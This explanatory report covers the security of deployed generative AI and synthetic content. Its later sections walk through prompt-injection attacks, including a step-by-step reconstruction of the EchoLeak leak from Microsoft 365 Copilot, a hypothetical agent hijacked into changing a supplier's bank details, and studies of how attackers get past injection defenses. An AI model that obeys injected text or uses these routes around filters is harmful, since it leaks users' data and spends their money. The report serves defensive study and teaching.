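# Securing Deployed Generative AI Systems and Identifying Synthetic Content

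## Generative AI products and synthetic content as security problems

Generative artificial intelligence (generative AI) is software that produces new text, images, video, audio or computer code after training on very large collections of examples. It raises two security problems. First, companies connect products built on generative models to mailboxes, customer records and payment systems, so an outsider who manipulates the model may gain the same access. Second, the technology lets almost anyone make synthetic content (text, images, video or audio that AI has generated or substantially altered), including deepfakes, which are synthetic images, videos or recordings that pass for real people, objects, places or events.

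### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that continues text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and replaces each with a number. The model takes in the whole sequence and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary, which can contain 100,000 or more, comes next. After "Please pay the attached", "invoice" might get 60% and "bill" 15%, with the rest spread over all the other tokens. The software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating this for each token of the reply. Because of the random draw, the same request can produce different answers, so passing a test once is weak evidence that the model will pass it again.

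A model's context is all the input it uses to produce its next output. In a customer-service chatbot, the context usually starts with the developer's instructions, which the customer never sees, followed by the conversation so far, any documents the software has looked up, and the customer's latest message. Markers show where each part begins, and the model is trained to treat the parts differently. But the model receives them all as one sequence of tokens, and any token in it can influence the next token the model produces. The model learns to follow the developer's instructions during training, and no separate mechanism enforces them.

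### From chatbot to agent

A model alone only turns one sequence into another, so a company has to add other software to make a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other applications. The deployment stack is everything between a trained model and its user, including the servers, stored data, accounts and interface.

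Some of that software consists of tools, which are functions that the product can run at the model's request, such as a web search, a calendar lookup or a bank transfer. The model itself only produces text, in an agreed format, that names the tool and its inputs. An ordinary program detects this text, runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. If a user asks the product to pay last month's printing bill, the model might first request a mail search for the printing company's name. The search results enter the context, the model requests the right attachment, and a few rounds later it requests a payment. A model that uses tools over several steps like this is called an agent.

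Permissions are set in the code around the model, not in the model itself. A mail search runs under whatever account the developer connected, and if that account can also delete mail, anyone whose text steers the model may be able to delete mail too. In most products, memory is a store of notes that the software saves during one session and copies into the context of a later one, while the model itself does not change. A misleading sentence saved in the notes on Monday can therefore affect a task on Thursday, when nobody is looking at the page it came from. Agents also work with less supervision than chatbots, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates their failures as riskier because people have less chance to step in before the harm is done.

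### How image, video and voice generators work

Many image generators use a method called diffusion. Developers add varying amounts of random noise to real, captioned pictures and train a network to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step, guided by the user's description, until a picture is left. Most systems do this on a compressed version of the image and expand it into pixels at the end. Video generators process a whole clip together so that a face stays consistent from frame to frame. Some now produce the soundtrack as well. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes how a small addition to such a model and a fairly short round of further training were enough to make the people in its videos speak in a voice taken from a short recording.

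Many voice generators work more like language models. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes one that cuts speech into slices of 80 milliseconds and represents each by 16 numbers, one for the content and the others for acoustic detail. The model receives the words to speak and a sample of the target voice, then predicts the numbers slice by slice, and a decoder turns them into sound. Its developers say it can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. NVIDIA's *How do I build a voice cloning system* (2026) gives 5 to 30 seconds as the clip length for the company's own product. "A few seconds" is therefore a fair summary of what a clone needs in 2026, and a voicemail greeting is often longer. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) presents a cloning model that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. Anyone can download the Qwen and ZONOS3-Mini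 models, and a developer cannot recall a model once people have copies.

### Attackers, assets and trust boundaries

Most of the security vocabulary for problems like these is older than generative AI. *Threat Modeling* (Meier, Mackman and colleagues, 2003), a Microsoft guide for web application developers, explains it using the example of a house. Jewellery in the house is an asset, something of value that needs protecting. The burglar is the attacker. An open door is a vulnerability, a weakness the attacker can use, and closing and locking it is the countermeasure.

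In the same house, the doorway is a trust boundary, a point where people (or, in a computer, data and requests) pass from a less trusted side to a more trusted one. The family checks callers at the door but not again at every room, so it matters a lot what they accept as proof there, which may be no more than a jacket with the gas company's logo. A threat model describes what in the house is worth stealing, who might come for it, how they could get in and what the family will do about it. OWASP's *Threat Modeling Project*, from a non-profit group that publishes guidance on software security, adds the question of whether the people responsible did a good enough job. Calling the house secure means little without saying against whom, since a strong lock may stop a passing thief but not a former lodger who kept a key.

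Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the line between the public internet and a private network as one example of a trust boundary in software. Its list of assets includes machine learning models, their training data, and intangibles such as customers' trust. Meier and colleagues state the old rule for data that crosses a boundary, which is to assume that the data is malicious and check it thoroughly. This is practical for a web form, where a date field can reject everything that isn't a date. But an agent that reads email has to accept ordinary prose, and no format check can separate a harmless sentence from one written to mislead the agent.

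### Two questions

People often use "AI security" to cover both whether a generative AI system does only what its owner permits and whether a piece of content is what it appears to be. These questions involve different evidence and remedies.

The question of permission concerns a system whose owner can read its logs, cut back its accounts, switch it off, or decide in advance which actions require a person's approval. The question of authenticity usually concerns an item from outside. The recipient cannot inspect the computer that made it and may have only the item itself to go on.

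Listeners also cannot reliably identify cloned voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker about 80% of the time. They judged correctly whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Close resemblance to a known voice is weak evidence that a recording is genuine, even when software measures the resemblance. Clark and colleagues used an automatic comparison, on a scale up to 100, to score how closely their clones matched a sample of each speaker. The clones averaged 81.2, while other genuine recordings of the same speakers averaged 73.8. The comparison slightly favors the clones because the same scoring model supplied part of the reward in the last stage of training, but they had already reached 79.8 before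 that stage. On the rougher recordings in the test, the genuine clips scored slightly higher than the clones.

Whether an AI system is secure and whether content is genuine are separate questions. A genuine email from a real supplier can contain text that misdirects an AI agent, for example because someone has broken into the supplier's mailbox. A forged recording can also pass through an AI system that works as its owner intended. Nor is synthetic content necessarily dishonest, since a letter that a finance director has a model draft and then signs is still what it appears to be.

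Both problems can occur in one office, as in this hypothetical case. A wholesaler uses an agent to read incoming invoices, match them to orders and prepare payments, which the bookkeeper releases at the end of the day. An email arrives that seems to come from a regular supplier. The attached invoice gives a new bank account and includes a passage, meant for the agent, stating that the change is already approved. The agent updates the supplier's record. This is a failure of permission, since nobody at the wholesaler authorized the update. It happened because the developer had given the agent an account that could edit bank details, and the agent treated a stranger's text as though it came from the firm.

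The bookkeeper notices the new account number and hesitates. Then a voice message arrives that sounds like the finance director, saying the supplier has changed banks and the payment is urgent. The bookkeeper releases the money. No AI system belonging to the wholesaler failed at this step. The bookkeeper accepted a cloned voice as proof of who was speaking, which makes this a failure of authenticity. The wholesaler is made up, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* documents criminals using AI-generated content to get money out of people.

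Fixing only one of these weaknesses would leave the other open. If the agent had been unable to edit bank details, the bookkeeper might still have entered the new account number because of the voice message. If the bookkeeper had called the director back on a number already on file, this payment would have stopped, but the false account would still be in the supplier's record, and a less careful colleague might pay the next invoice to it. Without needing a password or breaking into a server, the attacker got material across a trust boundary twice, once into the agent's context and once to the bookkeeper, and both times it was trusted more than it should have been.

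### Neighbouring subjects

Much work on AI aims to make models harmless in themselves, so that they refuse to help build a weapon, for example, or don't pursue goals their developers never intended. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes this from security by intent, defining safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. The paper illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which will no longer match if noise garbles the text. An attacker's changes may look the same to the receiver, but the checksum won't reveal them, because the attacker can compute a new one for the altered message. Detecting tampering requires a code that depends on a secret key.

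Usage varies, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that others count malicious use under "safety" as well. Safety and security also overlap in practice, since a successful attack can cause the harm that safety work tries to prevent. The distinction is still useful for agents, because an action such as forwarding a file is nearly always harmless, and whether it is harmful in a given case depends on who asked and who will receive the file. A model that refuses to help with weapons can still send payroll data to a stranger, while a model without that training gives an attacker very little to steal if it has no tools or private data.

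AI can also be used to attack or defend ordinary computer networks. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates these uses from the security of AI systems themselves. Its "Secure" area covers AI systems, their supply chains and the other systems and data they rely on. "Defend" covers using AI to help security teams, for instance by sorting real threats from large numbers of alerts, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. The draft is not yet final. NIST's page for the project, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the public comments as still under review.

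The question of permission falls within "Secure". The question of authenticity fits the scheme less well. A cloned voice on the bookkeeper's phone is an attack that uses AI, so it belongs partly to "Thwart", but people can also doubt whether a news photograph or a student's essay is authentic when nobody has attacked a network.

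## The layers of a deployed AI system

The deployment stack consists of layers that often belong to different organizations. A company mail assistant that reads the inbox, searches the shared files and sends replies uses all of these layers. If a customer writes to ask when their contract ends, the assistant passes the customer's message and the company's contract through software that the company may have written, bought, rented or downloaded.

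### From the weights to the stored documents

The lowest layer is the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. The developer that trained the model controls them, unless it has published them for anyone to download. The weights don't change when the model reads the customer's email, but they do depend on the training data, so someone who tampers with that data, or with the weights file on its way to the company, can change how the assistant behaves. Attackers may also try to copy the model, either by stealing the file or by model cloning, which means collecting enough of the model's answers to train a second model that imitates it.

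An inference server is the computer that loads the weights and produces the reply token by token. The model provider usually runs it, and the company sends it the whole context over the internet, including the customer's message and the contract. A fault on the provider's machines could expose both. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes another risk, "unbounded consumption", in which attackers use uncontrolled requests to disrupt a service, run up its bills or clone its model. OWASP lists it among the ten leading risks for applications built on large language models (LLMs). Anyone who can email the company can make the mail assistant run the model, and one very long attachment may cost more to process than a hundred short messages. OWASP therefore asks for limits on tokens and spending as well as on the number of requests,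 according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the list by the security vendor Invicti.

The application code sits above the server and is written by the company's developers or by the vendor that sold it the assistant. This code detects a new email, assembles the context, sends it to the inference server and acts on the reply. It also supplies the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of the context, which might tell the model to be polite and never discuss prices. This layer receives strangers' emails and passes the model's output to other programs. A common mistake is to trust that output because it came from the company's own system, for instance by passing it unchecked to a database.

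The model was not trained on the customer's contract, so the software has to find it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program cuts documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question the same way and copies the closest passages into the context. The company controls the document store, but many other people can write to it, including anyone allowed to save a file in a shared folder. The search also has to enforce each file's permissions, or a question about contracts may return a page from the personnel records. An instruction planted in the store, like a misleading line in the assistant's saved notes, can keep affecting later sessions, as Invicti points out.

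### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

A connector is software that lets the model read from or act on another system, such as a mail server or file store. Developers once wrote a separate connector for each pairing of an AI product and an outside service. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). MCP is a shared format for these connections, so one mail connector can work with many assistants.

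The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation describes three kinds of program. The host is the application, here the mail assistant, which holds the conversation and enforces the rules on consent. The host contains clients, each of which talks to exactly one server. An MCP server is a program that offers the model tools or data from an outside system. The mail assistant would have one client for the mail server and another for the file server.

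Before the customer's question arrives, each client requests a list of tools from its server, and the host adds their names and descriptions to the context. When the question arrives, the model produces text that names the file-search tool and the customer's company. If the host allows the call, the client sends the tool's name and inputs to the file server. The server runs the search and returns the contract, which the host adds to the context. The model then produces text that names the tool for sending mail, and the same steps follow with the mail server. If a server first needs input from the user, such as confirmation, it can return a request for it, and the client repeats the original call with the user's answer attached.

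That way of asking for input is part of the current version, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released on 28 July 2026. This version is stateless, so each request carries everything the server needs to interpret it. The request's header now also includes the tool's name, so a company can block the send-mail tool at a gateway without inspecting the rest of the message. To make logins more secure, a client must now check which login service issued an authorization response before using it, and it may not reuse one service's credentials with another.

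These rules limit what a malicious or faulty server can see. The file server should receive the search terms but not the whole conversation, and it should not be able to see into the mail server. However, the host collects the results from both servers in one context, where a sentence in an email can influence the next request to the file server. Login checks don't prevent this because the request comes from the right client with valid credentials. Tool descriptions can also influence the model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies, warns that models are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

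The Model Context Protocol project reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, but automated systems can download the same kit many times, so the figure doesn't show how many users there are. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 950 servers in the company's own directory. An administrator can authorize a connector once for a whole organization, and employees in the chosen groups then have it from their first login. This saves a lot of setup, but one careless approval can open a connection for an entire department.

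### Accounts, screens and unapproved tools

Each connector acts through an account, and the company's administrators decide what that account may do. The mail assistant needs to read one employee's inbox and send from that address. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners cite an email assistant that can write to any inbox as an example of overly broad permissions. A person with few rights could get such an assistant to do what they could not do themselves, a pattern called the confused deputy. The assistant may also keep using access the company has withdrawn if the software checks permissions only when it starts.

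The user interface determines what the employee can check before a reply goes out. Employees have a fair chance of catching a mistake if the screen shows the recipient, the full text and the attachments, but very little chance if it shows only a summary and a "Send" button. The vendor or the company's developers control this layer. The interface can also leak data. Invicti notes that some interfaces automatically load outside resources, such as images, from addresses in the model's output. Loading one sends a request to an outside server, and if an attacker has influenced the address, the request can carry private text.

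Employees may also use AI tools that the company never approved, such as by pasting a customer's email into a personal chatbot account or connecting a private assistant to the work calendar. The company's data then passes through a second deployment stack with its own provider, storage and accounts, and the company's administrators cannot see its logs or restrict its permissions. When OWASP (2025) released its list of risks for agents, Keren Katz, a leader of that work, said companies were often exposed without realizing that agents were running in their environments. OWASP gave no figures for how often this happens.

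### Who is responsible for what

Control of each layer depends on how the company obtained the assistant. The table shows the usual division for three arrangements, though contracts vary.

| Layer | Built on a rented model | Built on downloaded weights | Bought as a finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Model provider | Company holds a copy that the developer trained | Vendor or its model provider |
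| Inference server | Model provider | Company or its cloud host | Vendor or its model provider |
| Application code and system prompt | Company | Company | Vendor, with some settings left to the company |
| Documents and memory | Company | Company | Company owns the data, vendor often stores it |
| Connectors | Company and each server's operator | Company and each server's operator | Vendor, company administrators and each server's operator |
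| Accounts and permissions | Company | Company | Company |
| User interface | Company | Company | Vendor |
| Unsanctioned use | Company, as far as it can detect it | Company, as far as it can detect it | Company, as far as it can detect it |

When a company rents a model, the provider has to protect the weights and servers, keep customers' data apart and train the model to resist manipulation as well as training allows. The company has to choose which mailboxes and folders the assistant can reach, which connectors to trust and which replies need a person's approval. Neither can do the other's job, because a provider that receives a request to email a contract cannot tell whether the address belongs to the customer or to a competitor, and the company cannot retrain the provider's model.

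The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners divide their advice by stage. The advice on design is mainly for developers, the advice on development for developers and vendors, and the advice on deployment and operation for vendors and operators, the organizations that run the agents. For example, developers should give each agent its own cryptographic identity and minimal privileges, and operators should keep those privileges to a minimum while the agent is in use. Designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need human approval.

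Both the model provider and the deploying company have to deal with prompt injection, in which the model follows text supplied as data as if it were an instruction. The provider can make this less likely, but OWASP, quoted by Invicti, advises assuming that someone will eventually fool the model and building the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks. The deploying company therefore has more responsibility, because it decides what a fooled model can access.

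### Wrong answers and leaked prompts

Suppose the assistant tells the customer that the contract ends on 1 March when it ends on 1 February. Lin and colleagues distinguish unintended harm from deliberate attack, and by that distinction an accidental misreading is not a security failure. Yet OWASP includes "misinformation" among its ten risks. Infosecurity Magazine gives the definition as false, incomplete or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an agent's action. The argument for including it is that an agent can act on a wrong answer. Invicti gives the hypothetical case of a coding assistant that invents a software flaw and files an urgent report, wasting three hours of an engineer's time.

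A good argument against so wide a definition is that it would make the security team responsible for every factual error. The cause of a wrong answer and what the assistant could do with it help distinguish security failures from reliability failures. Misreading the contract is a reliability failure, but if an outsider had put an altered contract in the shared folder, the failure is one of security, because the stack treated the document as trustworthy without any basis. If the assistant misread the date and then deleted the "expired" customer's files, the misreading is still an accident, but the power to delete files without approval is a security weakness that an attacker could also have used.

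The harm from a leaked system prompt similarly depends on what the prompt contained. If it only asks for polite replies, the leak does no harm. If it contains the mail server's password, the leak is serious, but the mistake was putting the password there. The harder case is a prompt that tells the model never to send contracts outside the company. If the mail software enforces that rule, an attacker gains little by reading it, but if only the prompt enforces it, the company had a problem before the leak. SecureFlag, a security training company, also argues that the real risk lies in the lapses a prompt reveals rather than in its wording.

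OWASP's 2026 list replaces "system prompt leakage" with "hidden context exposure", which also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policies and anything else in the context that the user does not see. OWASP advises treating all of this as discoverable. A leak that is not itself a breach, such as a list of the mail assistant's tools, can still help an attacker decide what to try next. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, draws on research into more than 170 working assistants and reports that an assistant may refuse a direct request for sensitive data yet reveal which tools it has and what it will refuse. Meiri's employer, Akamai, is about to sell a detector for this kind of probing, so it has an interest in the finding, but the reasoning is sound.

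### The main frameworks and their status

OWASP (2026) published the current LLM list on 3 August 2026. It sorts risks by type of weakness. Prompt injection is first and sensitive information disclosure is second. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its task needs, is third, up from sixth in the previous edition. The rest, in order, are supply chain weaknesses, poisoned data or models, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, flaws in the embeddings used for retrieval, and model output that other software handles unsafely.

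For the first time, OWASP checked its members' votes against recorded incidents. Invicti reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and gave the votes 75% of the weight and the incidents 25%. The two rankings differed most on misinformation, which was near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have fallen outside the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies defend against it so heavily that few clean cases reach the databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried prompt injection or victims seldom noticed it, so the incident data cannot be used to determine how common it is.

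OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, dated 9 December 2025 (OWASP, 2025), covers models that can use tools, keep a memory between sessions and set off events elsewhere, whereas the LLM list treats the model as a component of an application. At the agentic list's release, OWASP highlighted the entries on agent behavior hijacking, tool misuse and exploitation, and identity and privilege abuse. The mail assistant needs both lists because it summarizes messages for employees and also acts by sending replies. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation, to extend its guidance to controls that operate while an agent is running.

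On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced the six-agency guidance, which comes from government bodies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance groups risks into those arising from privileges, design and configuration, the agent's behaviour, the structure connecting agents and tools, and the difficulty of tracing who or what caused an action. The agencies see AI security as part of ordinary cybersecurity and tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advice would rule out most company mail assistants, because an ordinary inbox contains contracts, personal details and password-reset links.

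The same event can appear under several headings. If a hostile email gets the assistant to send a contract to a stranger, the event fits at least three entries on the LLM list: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. On the agentic list, it would count as behavior hijacking and tool misuse. The six agencies would call it a privilege risk if the account could open too many files, a behavior risk because an outsider manipulated the agent, and an accountability risk if no one could tell from the logs which email was responsible. Adding up incidents across these frameworks would therefore count some more than once.

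NIST starts from the protections an organization should have, which it catalogues as security controls in SP 800-53. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls tailored from a standard baseline. NIST plans overlays for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists only an annotated outline for predictive AI, from January 2026, so there is not yet a draft overlay for something like the mail assistant. NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

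The Cyber AI Profile, the preliminary draft by Megas and colleagues, organizes its advice by the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which include protecting systems, detecting attacks and recovering from them. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions on the draft in April and May. NIST is still reviewing the comments, though it had planned to release the next stage, an initial public draft, during 2026.

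None of these documents is binding by itself. The OWASP lists are voluntary, the six agencies make recommendations, and the NIST texts are drafts. US federal agencies must already use the SP 800-53 catalogue for their own systems, but the AI overlays do not yet add to that duty. A company can still bind itself by contract to follow one of the frameworks. Data-protection law also applies to personal information in a mailbox whether or not an AI system reads it. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a law firm's briefing, suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could come to use the voluntary Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for whether a company took reasonable care.

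## Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows text supplied as data as though it were an instruction. This is how a stranger's invoice got the wholesaler's agent to change a supplier's bank details. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's advisory body on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The article dates the term to 2022 and places the mistake in the application, where developers join their own instructions to untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the model's response as if a firm boundary separated the two.

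In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the product. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes an early case in which Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, used one short message to get Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its developer's instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the text somewhere the product will later read it, such as an email, a web page or a shared file, and needs no access to the product. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV instructing the model to approve it. NIST uses the term "agent hijacking" for indirect injection that causes an agent to take unintended, harmful actions.

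Attackers already plant such text on public websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. Google scanned successive versions of a public web archive and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. This relative increase doesn't show how common such pages are. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

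Jailbreaking can look like prompt injection but is a different attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intentions the attacker defeats. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's developer, usually to get harmful content the model was trained to refuse, whereas in a prompt injection someone else works against the user, for instance to steal the user's files. Direct injection doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the user works against the company that built the product, perhaps to read its hidden instructions or get an unauthorized discount. Some writers count jailbreaks as a kind of prompt injection, so a published "injection rate" may cover either.

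Attackers can also hijack an agent without prompt injection. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another browser extension could start the assistant's built-in tasks by faking a user's click, because the assistant didn't check that the click was real. The flaw is in ordinary code, which can perform that check reliably.

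### Why databases can separate code from data

Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website lets staff look up customers by surname, and a carelessly written program builds the command by pasting the typed name between two single quotation marks. This works for Smith but produces an error message for O'Brien, because the apostrophe also marks the end of a piece of text in SQL, so the database treats "Brien" as part of the command. In an attack called SQL injection, the attacker types an entry in which the text after the apostrophe is a valid command, and the database runs it.

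A parameterised query prevents SQL injection. In a surname search, for example, the program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name, then supplies the name separately. The database has already worked out the command's structure, so it can only compare the name with the surnames on file, whatever characters it contains. This protection also covers entries no one has tried before, because it doesn't depend on predicting what attackers will type.

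A language model has no equivalent of the placeholder in a parameterized SQL query, because it receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. The markers that separate instructions from data are also tokens, and no step in the computation prevents the model from treating the text after them as instructions.

Writing for the NCSC, David C warns that prompt injection may never have a cure equivalent to the one for SQL injection, because inside the model there is only ever a "next token". Security specialists who know SQL injection tend to expect such a cure. David C suggests regarding the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". An ordinary confused deputy, such as the mail assistant that can write to any inbox, is a design error that developers can fix. David C argues that a language model will always be open to this confusion, so developers should reduce the likelihood and the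 damage, and should reconsider using a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

The article also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites that lacked protection. A decade of breaches followed before safer defaults made the attacks rare. David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as companies build generative AI into most of their applications. It may turn out worse, because website owners had a complete remedy for SQL injection.

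### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak internal data by sending a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack of the same name. The attacker has no account at the company and cannot put questions to Copilot. The employee only has to use Copilot as usual, and does not need to open an attachment or click on anything. The attack crosses five boundaries in turn.

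The email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft used to catch prompt injections. The classifier checked for text that resembled an attack, and it missed the email because the researchers had worded it as an ordinary business request to a human reader.

When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the retrieval software copied the email into the context along with the company's confidential files. This was the central failure, because the model then followed the stranger's text as an instruction about those files. Aim Security calls this an "LLM scope violation". Copilot's file permissions did not prevent it, because Copilot opened only files that the employee was allowed to read.

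Copilot could not send email on its own, so the data had to leave inside its answer, as part of a web address. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers, but it did not recognize an alternative way of writing them, so it left links written that way in place.

An employee would still have had to click the link, but the chat window loaded images automatically, so an image address containing the data sent a request as soon as the answer appeared. The interface treated an address from the model's output as though Microsoft had chosen it.

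The last barrier was a list of approved domains, which stopped the browser from loading images from anywhere else. One Microsoft service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request, so approving its domain in effect approved every destination the service could reach. The browser contacted this service, which passed the request on to the attacker's server.

Microsoft began fixing the flaw in the spring and finished the work on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips some links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict outside communications in certain contexts. These changes block particular routes for getting malicious instructions in and data out, but the model may still follow instructions in an email instead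 of treating them only as information. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against a real customer, but EchoLeak showed that a widely used product could leak data in this way.

### Defenses inside and around the model

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source. The usual order puts the model developer's rules first, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's, while documents and tool results have no authority. The training examples contain conflicts between these sources. In one, a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a request for the user's passwords, and the developer rewards the model for writing the summary and ignoring the request for passwords. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company also trains the model against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for injections that still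 work, while preserving the model's ability to finish legitimate tasks.

Ranking instructions by source can make successful attacks much rarer, but it cannot guarantee that the model will apply the ranking to an email unlike any in its training. Cases in which the user has delegated authority also remain hard. If an employee asks the mail assistant to "do what the client asks", the client's email legitimately contains instructions, and the model has to work out how far the permission extends.

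Training a model on more attacks does not necessarily make it more resistant to prompt injection. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers in Canada, China and Sweden ran two automated attack tools against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. One tool succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while the other succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection and tested both versions with three attacks that were new to them. In the worst case, attacks hijacked the version trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the version trained on the smaller one.

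The test used only forty tasks, and the researchers chose ones on which the original model was already weak, but they saw the same pattern in three of four setups. They think the tools kept rewording a few successful tricks, so the larger collection contained mostly copies. Their method, PIPETTE, rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. This check also addresses a problem with ordinary training, which teaches the agent to abandon the whole task whenever the data looks suspicious. Abandoning the task prevents theft, but it also lets anyone who can email the agent stop it from working.

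Developers can mark untrusted text without retraining the model. The application wraps an email in special markers, and the developer instructs the model to treat whatever is inside them as information. A related method repeats the user's request after the email, so that the request comes last in the context. David C accepts that marking makes attacks harder. Ordinary software can guarantee that an outsider's email never contains a genuine marker, but nothing can guarantee that the model will treat the marked text as information.

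An input filter examines text before it reaches the model. A list of banned phrases is the weakest kind because an attacker can reword a request to avoid them. Classifiers generalize better, but EchoLeak got past one, and a classifier that rejects a whole email also discards its legitimate content. *CommandSans* (2025) presents a filter that tries to remove only the instructions from a tool's results. In one comparison, it cut the attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal, to 13.8%, compared with 40.7% for an injection detector.

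Output filters examine what the model produces before a person or program acts on it. A filter that estimates whether an answer is suspicious is as fallible as one that screens emails. A fixed rule can be more reliable. For example, if the chat window never loads outside images, an injection cannot leak data through them, even if the model follows the injected instructions. This rule blocks only that route, and only if the software recognizes every form an image can take. Stronger designs also apply fixed rules to the agent's actions, to limit what the model can do if an injection succeeds.

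### What happens when attackers adapt

Developers often test a defense with a fixed list of known attacks, which shows only whether it stops those attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks or injections, ranging from added instructions to retrained models, using attacks tailored to each one. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed attack texts, scored the results and used the best to propose better ones. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

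The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defenses, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The contrast was sharpest for a defense that marks text and another that repeats the user's request. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 everyday tasks, such as managing email or booking travel, and 629 security test cases. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while attacks found by an automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. The human participants found 265 working attacks on the defense that marks text and 178 on the one that repeats the request.

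The study tested whether each defense could be broken, not how much effort that would take, so it gave attackers plenty of computing power and sometimes a view of the model's internal workings. It also tested the defenses one at a time, whereas a product may combine several. The results therefore don't show that an ordinary criminal would succeed 90% of the time against a commercial assistant, but they do show that a near-zero score against a fixed list of attacks is very poor evidence of security. This also applies to scores published since the study.

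People attacking commercial models directly have had less success per attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK and US government AI institutes and several laboratories. The 464 participants made over 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, trying to hijack an agent without the user noticing. They succeeded against every model, with more than 8,000 successes across 41 scenarios, or roughly 3% of attempts. The participants were skilled and persistent, but they were also experimenting, so many failures were presumably early versions of attacks that later worked.

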